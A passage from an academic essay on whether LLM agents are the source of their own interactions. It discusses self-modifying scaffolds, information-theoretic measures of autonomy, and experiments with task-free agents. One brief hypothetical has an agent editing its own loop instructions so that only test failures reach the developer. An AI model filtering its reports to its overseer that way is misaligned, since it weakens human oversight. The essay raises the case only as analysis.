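Notes are the weakest case because they only add information. If the coding agent records that the tests need a running database, it will probably avoid a mistake next week, but the agent and the code can still affect each other only in the same ways as before. The note therefore looks more like a new value of S than a new value of p.

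An agent may also be able to influence its later interactions by editing its instructions. Claude Code's repeating tasks can take their instructions from a file called loop.md, and rickhigh reports that edits made while the loop is running take effect in the next round. The feature is meant for users, but an agent with permission to edit the file could presumably change it too. Adding "only contact the developer when a test fails" would change what reaches the developer, but only if the model followed the instruction in later rounds, because nothing in the scaffold enforces it.

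Tools constrain a model more strictly, since a model without a web browser can't open a web page, whatever it writes. Barandiaran and Almendros say that tools define the "bodies", interfaces and environments of LLM agents, which implies that changing the tools changes the coupling itself. Suppose the shop's full set of tests takes ten minutes, and the agent writes a small program that runs only the relevant one in five seconds. It can then get feedback after every edit. If it connects itself to the shop's error reports, it opens a new channel. Changing its own tools is the closest parallel to the diver leaving the ground, because the change determines which influences can operate afterwards.

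The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, extends this to the scaffold. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, including its tools for viewing and editing files. A fixed procedure tests each new version on programming problems and stores it in an archive, and later versions can start from archived ones. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50% with the same underlying language model.

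These changes are systematic and repeated, as the 2009 definition requires, and better editing tools change how an agent and a codebase affect each other. But the researchers chose the test problems and the procedure for selecting which version to build on, and the agent couldn't change that procedure. Each round also creates a new agent and leaves the old one in the archive, so the process is as much like breeding as like one individual changing how it lives.

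A model's weights normally don't change in use. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a harness may adapt an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning, based on feedback on its actions. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training examples from a new text. A standard training procedure then adjusted the weights, and a further round of training rewarded the model for writing the kinds of examples that had improved later answers. A model updated this way responds differently to the same prompt after a new experience. Since the weights belong in Q, a change to them can be modulation if it depends on the system's own state. Here the content of the change came from the model's output, but the researchers decided when it happened and what counted as an improvement.

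So an agent that rewrites its tools or schedule can meet the weaker version of the asymmetry condition if the rewriting depends on its own state and not just on the user's instructions. Suppose the developer says only "fix the failing test", and the agent writes a program that runs just that test because the full set is slow. More of that change is the agent's own than if the developer had asked for the program, in which case the change would be mostly the developer's.

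A thermostat also satisfies the modulation equation, but it always changes the same condition in the same way. An agent that can write new tools can change conditions that its designers didn't list, and it can revise how it responds to what it observes. López-Díaz and Gershenson require that kind of revision for agency, but they also require the system to produce and maintain itself, which none of these systems does.

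### Does every run begin with a person?

A common objection is that every run traces back to a human. The model may have scheduled the latest wake-up, but a user started the loop. If a heartbeat started the run, somebody installed the program and left the default interval in place. Even an agent that rewrites its own scaffold began with one that researchers wrote. On this argument, the source of an activity is whoever started the chain of events that led to it, and that is always a person.

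But organisms have outside causes too. A bacterium exists because another bacterium divided, and a kitten had parents. If a system had to start its own chain of causes to be the source of something, nothing would be the source of anything, not even the person who typed the prompt.

A defender of the argument could answer that parents cause a kitten to exist but don't tell it what to do, whereas a prompt gives the run a goal. This difference is real, but it concerns goals, and so normativity. "Fix the failing test" sets a goal but leaves open which files to read, which tools to write and how long to wait. The eight-word prompt in the Bottleneck Labs experiment left even more open.

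Another answer is that a young animal comes to maintain itself, while an agent program still depends on people for electricity, payment and repairs. This is also true, but it concerns individuality. Neither answer shows that changes in the interaction during the run come from the person.

The argument's strongest remaining point is that people keep control during a run, because they can withdraw a permission, cancel a wake-up or stop the program. But being able to stop someone doesn't make you the source of what they do. A parent can carry a toddler out of the room, but until then the toddler's running about is her own doing. How much the user's control matters therefore depends on how often the user exercises it, which varies between runs.

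### The fixed parts of the system

A footnote in the 2009 paper raises a more technical objection, because it excludes systems driven by a fixed internal controller. The scaffold may be such a controller. In most products, its code calls the model, carries out the model's requests, and stops when there are none. Nothing that happens during a run changes this code.

This objection is persuasive for a timer that goes off every 30 minutes. It also applies to a token limit, or to a rule that certain commands need approval, if the agent can't change the limit or rule. It is less persuasive for the inner loop. The scaffold makes another call only when the model has requested a tool, so the rest of the system affects whether the loop continues. The loop also determines very little of what happens in each round, just as a heart that beat at a fixed rate would keep an animal alive without determining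 where it walks.

The model's weights may be a better target. They influence nearly every decision in the run, and in an ordinary agent the other parts can't alter them. A tendency built in by training, such as working until the tests pass, stays the same whether or not it suits the system as a whole. The model's output does depend on memory and tool results, but not in the way a brain's activity depends on hunger and fatigue. Those are states of the animal and affect what is good for it, while a failed test is information about the shop's program rather than the agent's own condition.

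The objection is therefore some reason to doubt that an ordinary LLM agent is an agent in the strict sense, because the full definition requires the system as a whole to regulate its coupling with its environment. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an LLM agent meets the weaker version of interactional asymmetry, which requires only that changes in the coupling originate somewhere inside the system.

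### Starting a run and sustaining it

The 2024 paper requires an agent to be both "the origin and sustained source" of its interaction. In a loop, a system can easily meet one requirement without the other. A child on a swing may need a push to get going and then keep the swing moving by pumping her legs. Similarly, the developer starts the coding agent, and the agent's requests produce most of what follows.

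The reverse can also happen, when a heartbeat starts a run from inside the scaffold but the model finds nothing on its checklist and gives the standard reply that nothing needs attention. If the scaffold is part of the system, the system has originated a run but has hardly any activity to sustain.

Neither is quite what the 2009 definition requires, because an agent only has to modulate its coupling at certain times. But sustained activity gives a system many more opportunities to do so. While a model that answers one question can do little except stop, one that works for hours may write tools, open and close channels, and set its own delays, even though it began with someone else's request.

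The environment also helps sustain the run. Each failing test gives the coding agent something else to respond to, and the run ends soon after the tests pass. The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent contributes. Relying on the environment doesn't make the agent passive, since a person pumping a swing also relies on gravity to bring it back.

### Long tasks and initiative

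In the 2025 version of their paper, Barandiaran and Almendros doubted that language models could work for long without people. In a chat, the user can ignore a wrong answer and steer the conversation back. They argued that in a loop, errors can build up. In their example, a system follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy but ends up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. They thought it was too early to say whether LLM agents could even operate "as if" they were genuine agents.

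The arithmetic behind this worry holds if nothing corrects the errors. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right is about 36%. But a loop can correct errors, because a failed test shows the model that something went wrong. Reid and colleagues give this as one reason agents do so well at software, where a program can check the result and mistakes show up quickly.

METR's measurements have made these doubts outdated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier figures show the same trend. GPT-5, added to METR's list in August 2025, has a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that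 take a person that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates this by running the model several times on each task and fitting a curve of its success rate against task length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, and the updated plot shows some capabilities still improving exponentially. Progress is less even on work that requires judgement. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

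METR says its time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can act autonomously. The hours in a 16-hour time horizon are human working hours, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. An agent could also run for weeks on very simple work without having a long time horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The testers also decide most of the five questions. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. Its staff choose the scaffold, start each run and set limits on tokens and time. This is a fair way to test ability, but a model could score perfectly without ever starting anything or changing the terms on which it works.

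METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody could write out the right steps in advance, so a model that succeeds must itself be choosing many of its next steps based on earlier ones, even though METR chose the task and started the run.

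## Measuring which side drives an interaction

METR's time horizons measure how long a task an agent can complete, but not how far the agent, rather than its surroundings, drives what happens. Several other measures could in principle quantify this. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected statistical measures in 2009, partly because the start of a single dive would barely affect them. But a developer can return a coding agent to the same starting point and run it a thousand times, so this objection is weaker for LLM agents than for divers.

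### Predicting a system from its own past

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test of influence based on prediction. If last week's rainfall improves a forecast of this week's river level, even when the forecast already uses the river's earlier levels, then rainfall influences the river in Granger's sense.

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, turned this into a measure of autonomy. A system is "G-autonomous" if its own past helps to predict its future, beyond what the past of its surroundings already predicts. To calculate this, one fits two forecasting models, one using only the surroundings and one that also uses the system's own past, and compares the variance of their errors:

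G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's own past / error variance with it)

If the system's past doesn't improve the prediction, the score is 0. If it cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Seth's later paper, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), applied the measure to a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation raised the score.

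The same methods can compare influence in both directions. *Granger Causal Connectivity Analysis*, a software manual, describes subtracting the influences coming into each part of a network from those going out. It calls a part with a high positive balance a causal "source" and one with a high negative balance a "sink". This seems very close to a measure of interactional asymmetry, but the manual's methods fit linear models to continuous quantities, such as voltages, and an LLM agent mostly exchanges text. In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth show that for quantities that follow a bell curve, Granger's test is equivalent to one based on reducing uncertainty. That second test can also be used on text, because uncertainty is as easy to define for words as for voltages.

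G-autonomy has other problems that different data wouldn't solve. It measures persistence as well as initiative. A log drifting across a lake would score high, because its current speed predicts its speed a second later well.

The score also depends on whether the model's text counts as part of the model or part of its surroundings. If the text counts as surroundings, the model scores zero whatever it writes, because software can recompute all its activations from the text, so past activations add nothing to the forecast. If the text counts as part of the model, the model's own past predicts much of what it does next. *Autonomy* (2008), which proposes a similar measure based on information, takes the division between system and environment as its starting point. One condition under which its first measure works well is that the system can't influence the environment. But an LLM agent leaves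 notes and edited files in its environment, so the environment's history contains much of the agent's own history.

### Counting bits in each direction

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, measures each direction of influence separately. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. Suppose that at each step i a system takes an action Aᵢ and then receives an observation Oᵢ. The directed information from its actions to its observations is

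I(A → O) = the sum over all steps of I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far provide about the latest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provided. The other direction has a matching formula:

I(O → A) = the sum over all steps of I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Massey and a co-author proved in 2005 that the two add up to the mutual information between the whole sequences:

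I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

This is the conservation law of directed information. Mutual information is the same whichever sequence comes first, so by itself it can't show which side influenced the other. The law splits mutual information into two parts that add up exactly to the total.

In a simple example, a user repeatedly flips a fair coin and types each result, and a system repeats it. The system's earlier replies don't help predict its next one, but the user's latest flip determines it completely, so one bit passes from the user to the system with each flip. No information passes back, because the flips don't depend on anything the system wrote.

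A second hypothetical system flips its own fair coin to choose which of two different files to read. Each choice removes one bit of uncertainty about what it will observe next. The files have no effect on later flips, so over ten steps the system sends ten bits and receives none. The mutual information is ten bits for both systems, but the directed measure differs between them.

| System | Bits per step from its actions to its observations | Bits per step from its observations to its actions |
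|---|---|---|
| Echoes a user's fair coin flips | 0 | 1 |
| Flips its own fair coin to choose a file | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses at random, but takes the first file 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reads the files in a fixed order | 0 | 0 |

The coin-flipping system gets the highest possible score as a source, although nothing depends on which file it reads. A Parkinson's tremor would also score as a source if its movements were somewhat unpredictable. The tremor's score is correct if the aim is to measure interactional asymmetry, since the tremor meets that condition too.

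The fixed-order system is a bigger problem. Suppose a coding agent always opens the pricing file after a certain test fails, because that is the sensible next step. This action determines what the agent sees next, but it contributes no bits because it was predictable. An agent that opened files at random would score higher. A model running at temperature zero, with the same prompt and files each time, would score zero in both directions even if it made large changes to the shop's software.

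G-autonomy and directed information can also give opposite results. The past flips of a fair coin don't help to predict the next one, so the coin-flipping system has a G-autonomy of zero. G-autonomy measures how far a system's behaviour follows from its own past, while directed information measures how much unpredictable difference that behaviour makes. People expect both from an agent, which may be why neither measure is convincing alone.

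### Empowerment and plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use directed information to define two properties of an agent. Empowerment, a concept from 2005, is its ability to influence what it will later observe. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one, because it can bring about more outcomes. Plasticity is how far observations influence what the agent does. In symbols,

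empowerment = the maximum of I(A → O) over the ways the agent could behave

plasticity = the maximum of I(O → A) over the environments it could face

Taking the maximum deals with the problem of predictable behaviour. A system that reads two files in a fixed order still has an empowerment of one bit per step, because it could have chosen between them at random. But an idle program with access to the same files would have the same empowerment, so the measure describes what a system's position allows it to do rather than what it does. Both quantities can also be calculated for a single agent in a single environment, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) does for plasticity, but then a predictable agent in a predictable environment scores zero again.

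Abel and colleagues also extend directed information to cover any two stretches of time. The original version requires sequences of equal length that start at the beginning. The extension could help measure modulation, which ordinary totals don't capture. An agent's single yes-or-no choice to connect itself to a new source of files adds at most one bit to the total, while a thousand random choices between two files add a thousand. But if the agent could reach two files before the connection and eight after it, its empowerment would rise from one bit per step to three. A rise like this, when the agent's own output caused it, is much closer to what the 2009 condition describes than a total for the whole run.

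Nobody can yet calculate this for a real LLM agent. The possible emails, files and web pages are far too many to list, and Abel and colleagues leave efficient estimation methods to future work.

Even with exact figures, we couldn't tell which side was the agent, because this framework defines agents and environments as the same kind of rule, one that takes the history of an exchange and gives probabilities for the next signal. Each side's empowerment is the other side's plasticity. In poker, for example, one player's power to influence the other equals the other's capacity to be influenced. If we swapped the labels on the coin-flipping system and its files, the files would be an agent with plasticity but no empowerment.

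Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. This rule excludes the echoing system and the coin-flipping one. But a thermostat is probably an agent under this rule, at least in a room where the temperature changes unpredictably, and so is any chatbot whose user reacts to its replies. The rule is therefore much weaker than the three conditions of 2009.

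The two quantities also limit each other because their sum is capped. If each side has only two possible signals, the sum can't exceed one bit per step. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from it. The cap is much higher for language models. With GPT-3's vocabulary, one token can carry up to 15.6 bits, which leaves plenty of room for influence in both directions.

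The measure also gives every agent a plasticity of zero in a fully predictable environment. When the agent repaired the shop's software, it turned to the pricing file because a test had failed. But the test was always going to fail in the same way, so by this measure its result had no influence on the agent. To detect the influence, one would have to vary the result and see whether the agent acted differently.

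Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, explains why such interventions matter. She compared many measures of autonomy on small simulated agents that had evolved to navigate a space. Measures based on watching the agents depend on the environment the agents are in. Causal measures involve putting an agent into states it might never reach by itself. The two approaches can give considerably different results for how far an agent's internal states determine its behaviour.

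### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions of this kind to define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can reduce the flow of water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

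Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but ice makes it slip, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. A mouse that switches to left has adapted to the change. The experimenter can also reverse the effect of the ice, so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose, and check whether it switches again.

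Two further checks identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cares about position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should also stop adapting to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments like these to label some variables in a set as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. They prove it works under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option.

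The coin-flipping system fails this test because it would keep flipping its coin even if one file became useless. A tremor also fails. The test therefore detects something that directed information can't, namely behaviour that serves a goal, but interactional asymmetry doesn't require such behaviour. The goal can come from the system or from someone else.

A thermostat also fails. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system, because its behaviour no longer adapts.

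The same verdict may not apply to a language model. Its weights don't change in use, but it can respond to news about the consequences of its actions. Suppose a coding agent is waiting for tests that take 20 minutes and has scheduled its next run to match. If the agent is told that the tests now take five minutes, it will presumably choose a shorter delay. A heartbeat set to 30 minutes would carry on as before. One could object that the model is following the same rule with a different input. However, Kenton and colleagues accept that people can be informed of a change by being told about it, and it would be odd not to accept this for a system that also takes in language.

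The result of the test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision, accuracy is its goal, and the thermometer is neither. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because it would have been different if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the model leaves out accuracy instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the goal.

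### Agency and reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), who also wrote about plasticity and empowerment, draw a general conclusion from cases like this. They start from the 2009 account but split normativity into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to reach it, which gives four properties. They argue that each property depends on a choice that someone has to make first, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

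The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or not, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, one could draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers.

The second choice, the set of causal variables, determines the source of action. The third is a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, since an observer can attribute a goal to anything. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The fourth is a decision about what counts as adapting. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not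 if the rule that maps its inputs to outputs has to change. The dispute about the model that is told the tests are faster is also about what counts as adapting.

Abel and colleagues' claim about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' report that the choice of variables affects the result of their test. This support is less direct than it seems, because a tremor is the source of its movements but fails the test. The choice of variables might therefore affect the result without affecting what the source is.

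The coin-flipping system shows more clearly that the measured direction depends on where we draw the system's boundary. With the coin inside the boundary, the system sends one bit per step and receives none. If we move the coin outside, the system only reads the coin and opens the file the coin indicates, so it receives one bit per step and sends none, like the system that echoes a user. The machinery is the same in both cases. This matters for real language models because the random draw that picks each token happens in software outside the network. If the system is the network alone, the randomness in its replies comes from its environment.

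The choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision in an LLM agent. For example, a heartbeat timer might make the agent check someone's email every 30 minutes. One modeller includes the person who set the interval and finds that they would have chosen a shorter one if urgent messages arrived more often. With that choice held fixed, nothing else changes the timer, so the modeller attributes the decision to the person. Another modeller leaves the person out and labels the timer a decision, because intervals across many users still tend to be shorter where urgent messages are common.

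When the language model chooses its own delay, it matters less whether the analysis includes the user. Even if the user's request is held fixed, the language model's output changes with information about how long the tests take, so the output counts as a decision either way. The user becomes the only candidate for driving the interaction if the analysis leaves out the language model's output and schedule and keeps only the request and the final result. Someone who says that a chatbot merely carries out requests may be describing the exchange in roughly this way.

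Abel and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues point out that their modellers don't contradict one another, because each describes a different relationship. And choosing variables that leave out the person who set the 30-minute interval is a poor way to find out who is responsible for it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train moves at one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, but both speeds are facts, and physics provides a rule for converting one into the other. Reference frames for agency have no such general rule yet, and Abel and colleagues leave even a mathematical definition of them to later work.

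### What a self-made boundary settles

An enactivist would reply that some boundaries don't depend on the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if a system is an individual only because an observer marks it off, then something must mark off the observer. If that takes a second observer, the second needs a third, and so on. The regress ends only if some systems mark themselves off, as a living cell does when it builds its own membrane. On this view, Abel and colleagues are right about thermostats and robots but wrong to extend the point to organisms.

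In their reply, López-Díaz and Gershenson also note that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of probabilistic description, and that this description alone isn't enough to tell which of them produce their own boundaries. Directed information has the same limitation, since one has to specify what counts as an action and what counts as an observation before calculating it.

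Some researchers have also tried to calculate where the boundary between an agent and its surroundings lies. Albantakis describes a method from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, that looks for the group of parts whose effects on one another are hardest to break down into separate pieces. A network in which signals travel only forwards always scores zero. A language model computes each token this way, so the network alone would presumably not count as separate from its surroundings. This agrees with the enactivist verdict, but an enactivist wouldn't accept the method as a full substitute for the enactivist criterion, because parts can be tightly connected without producing or repairing one another.

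The reply works well for the boundary, though not perfectly. A spider makes its web, the web catches the food that keeps the spider alive, and the web falls apart if the spider stops repairing it. By the test in the 2009 definition, the web may well be part of the individual, though most people would put it in the environment. But this disagreement can be investigated, because it is about which processes depend on which others, not about what the observer finds convenient. The reply also helps with goals, since a bacterium that fails to find food will die, whatever goal anyone attributes to it.

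The appeal to self-production is less successful against the argument about causal variables. Even if we agree that a bacterium ends at its membrane, a modeller still has to decide what to measure inside it. A model that includes only the sugar outside and the direction of swimming can't distinguish a bacterium whose metabolism guides it from one that follows sugar it can't use. Adding the state of the metabolism separates the two. Self-production makes the choice of that variable less arbitrary, because the cell's survival depends on its metabolism. But it doesn't determine the complete list of variables or how finely to divide them, so part of the argument still applies even to organisms.

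The reply does not help with either choice for an LLM agent. Farnsworth (2018) argues in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* that autonomous agency needs both a self-sustaining organisation and a built-in goal, and that so far only organisms have both. Enactivists agree with Abel and colleagues that if an LLM agent has no boundary of its own, someone else has to draw one. Any measurement of such an agent therefore holds only for the chosen boundary and variables.

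## Experiments with models left to act without a task

Researchers can also study who drives an interaction by giving an agent no task and recording what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, did this with six leading models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In each cycle, the model could reason, use its tools and write a response. The scaffold then immediately started the next cycle and passed the response back to the model as a private note to itself. The tools let the model store, search and delete memories and message a human operator, who answered briefly and didn't start conversations. The model couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

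### What the models did

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the model gave itself a project and worked through it in stages. One run of o3 began with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid, wrote code for it and found four bugs by reasoning through the code without running it. In four runs, the model tested hypotheses about itself. Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it first read its stored description of itself. The other seven runs were mostly philosophy. One run of Opus started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and ended by asking how to win its exchange with the operator.

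| Model | Runs with a project | Runs testing itself | Runs of philosophy | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

All the models had the same prompt and tools, so these differences must come largely from the models. Three runs are too few to show how consistently each model behaves, especially because Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Grok still produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human writing, not from self-awareness. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which also chose its own tasks, fits this explanation well. It wrote a calculator,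 a password generator, a leap-year checker and other stock programming exercises, and sometimes repeated one because it had not recorded the task as done.

The operator also affected the content. When Gemini asked what it was for, the operator said the aim was to see what an agent would investigate if free to choose. Opus dropped a comparison with Gödel's theorems after the operator challenged it. But a model usually heard from the operator only if it sent a message first, so it had some control over when the operator could influence it. This is the closest the experiment came to modulation in the 2009 sense. The models differed widely in how often they wrote to the operator, with o3 sending less than one message per run and Sonnet more than eight.

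### What kept the models going

The models chose most of the content, but the scaffold kept them running. It called each model again as soon as a cycle ended and stopped every run after the tenth cycle. A model couldn't pause, end the run early or choose when to continue, so the fact that all 18 runs stayed active doesn't show whether a model would have kept going by itself.

The system prompt also included instructions to take initiative. It described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and stated that "All activity must originate from you" and that there were no external triggers, even though the scaffold triggered every cycle. The models could therefore choose what to do, but they didn't decide to start. They explored a good deal within the terms of the experiment, but Szeider reports that none asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

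In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested ten models with several prompts and gave them an action that ended the run. The models worked in folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plan or a city's budget proposals. Nothing in a folder changed unless the model changed it, so the model had no new events to react to. Three prompts set no task (for example, "Do what you want."), and a fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Each run could last up to 50 turns.

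Without a task, only 18.7% of runs produced a file or a task that the model had set itself, compared with 86.0% of runs with the summary task. In 80.3% of the runs without a task, the model neither wrote a file nor ended the run. It mostly read files, often ones it had already read, until it ran out of turns or time. The models could end the run but usually didn't, and their continued activity was only weak evidence of initiative. In 32.4% of the runs without a task, the model stated that it needed an instruction, though it had no action for requesting one.

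Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. Szeider classed all its runs as philosophy or self-testing. Given Kozachek and Srivastava's folders but no task, it produced something in 32.2% of runs, typically by reading each file once, writing a single summary and stopping. The tools and measures also differed, and some of Szeider's philosophical runs might have counted as unproductive reflection in the later experiment. Still, the contrast suggests that Szeider's automatic restarts and instruction to explore explain some of the sustained activity.

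Production depended more on the model than on the wording of the open-ended prompts. It ranged from 0% of runs for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although over half of Apertus's runs produced only filler. Several of the ten models were small and none was among the strongest of 2026, so the overall figure may not apply to leading systems.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there without a task. They built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and tested how far objects flew. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one agent checked its notes for the shapes it had already made, then laid out a new one on the ground.

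The scaffold started each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Some agents answered these prompts without doing anything. One built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was resting, and then replied to each new prompt with a single full stop. These replies were still responses to the scaffold's calls, but a scaffold with a sleep option might have let the model control the pause.

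The starting files also described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this description and with a shorter system prompt. These runs test the effect of the instruction, but they kept the automatic restarts.

The researchers have better evidence that an agent's own history affects what it does later. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent's memory files remained. Most agents discovered that throwing the rock hard enough created extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers in a later test instead of six. The model's weights were the same, so the difference came from notes the agent had written during its own explorations. If those notes are part of the system, its behaviour depended on its state in the way the 2009 equations require. However,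 throwing a rock is not itself a change in the terms of an interaction.

### Changing the instruction and the clock

Removing an instruction can affect an agent's behaviour as much as adding one. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. They removed two parts of OpenClaw's default prompt, a statement that the agents had no independent goals and encouragement to stay silent when idle, and described the agents as artificial life. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes too, and acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged by itself. They counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a message sent after a heartbeat could qualify.

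In the same project, the researchers first set the heartbeat interval themselves and later let the agents change it. This is close to the control that Szeider's experiment lacked, but there was no comparison group, so the project can't show what difference the change made.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a model to control its own timing. The model could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for events and woke it, or manage a list of scheduled jobs. Eight models worked through simulated weeks of real news, market data and social media posts. On web-browsing tasks, agents with the sleep tool sometimes missed entire days, and they did much better with scheduled jobs. On a forecasting task, agents did worse with scheduled jobs because they woke too often and kept pushing their predictions towards certainty. A model's timing therefore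 depends partly on the scheduling tool that engineers give it, even if the model sets every wake-up. All these agents had a task, so the results don't show whether a model would wake itself without one.

### Tests of when to help

In another kind of experiment, an assistant observes a stream of events and must offer help at the right moments without being asked. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, built a system called ProactMem that calls a language model after every event, which either intervenes or does nothing. The system stores recent events, daily summaries and habits it has checked against the record. For example, if someone usually walks in the evening, it may suggest a walk around the usual time.

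The test covered 4,539 events from people's activity records, home sensors and software projects, and annotators marked 729 of them as the right moments to intervene. ProactMem reached an F1 of 52.6%. F1 combines precision, the share of interventions that came at a right moment, with recall, the share of right moments that the system caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that intervened after every event would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 16.1%, for an F1 of 27.7%. ProactMem is clearly better, but on the activity records it still intervened at 46.1% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, or 34.4% with a larger model. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a more extreme case. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested on keeping someone's calendar up to date from their chat messages, it made changes in 96.5% of the steps that needed none.

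A separate network can decide when a language model should act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, used a small one with 1.16 million trainable parameters and a fixed text encoder. The network reads a graph that links a user's recent actions to the files, applications and web pages involved. It estimates whether the latest event requires help, and runs the language model only if the estimate is at least 0.5. Given one event that required help and one that didn't, the network ranked the first higher about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model they tested in the same role.

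Across 14 language models, adding the network raised the F1 of the resulting suggestions by an average of 16.7 points. The network also identifies relevant files and pages for the language model, and better timing explains only a small part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues kept that information the same and compared the network's timing with triggering the language model after every event, the gain was 3.2 points.

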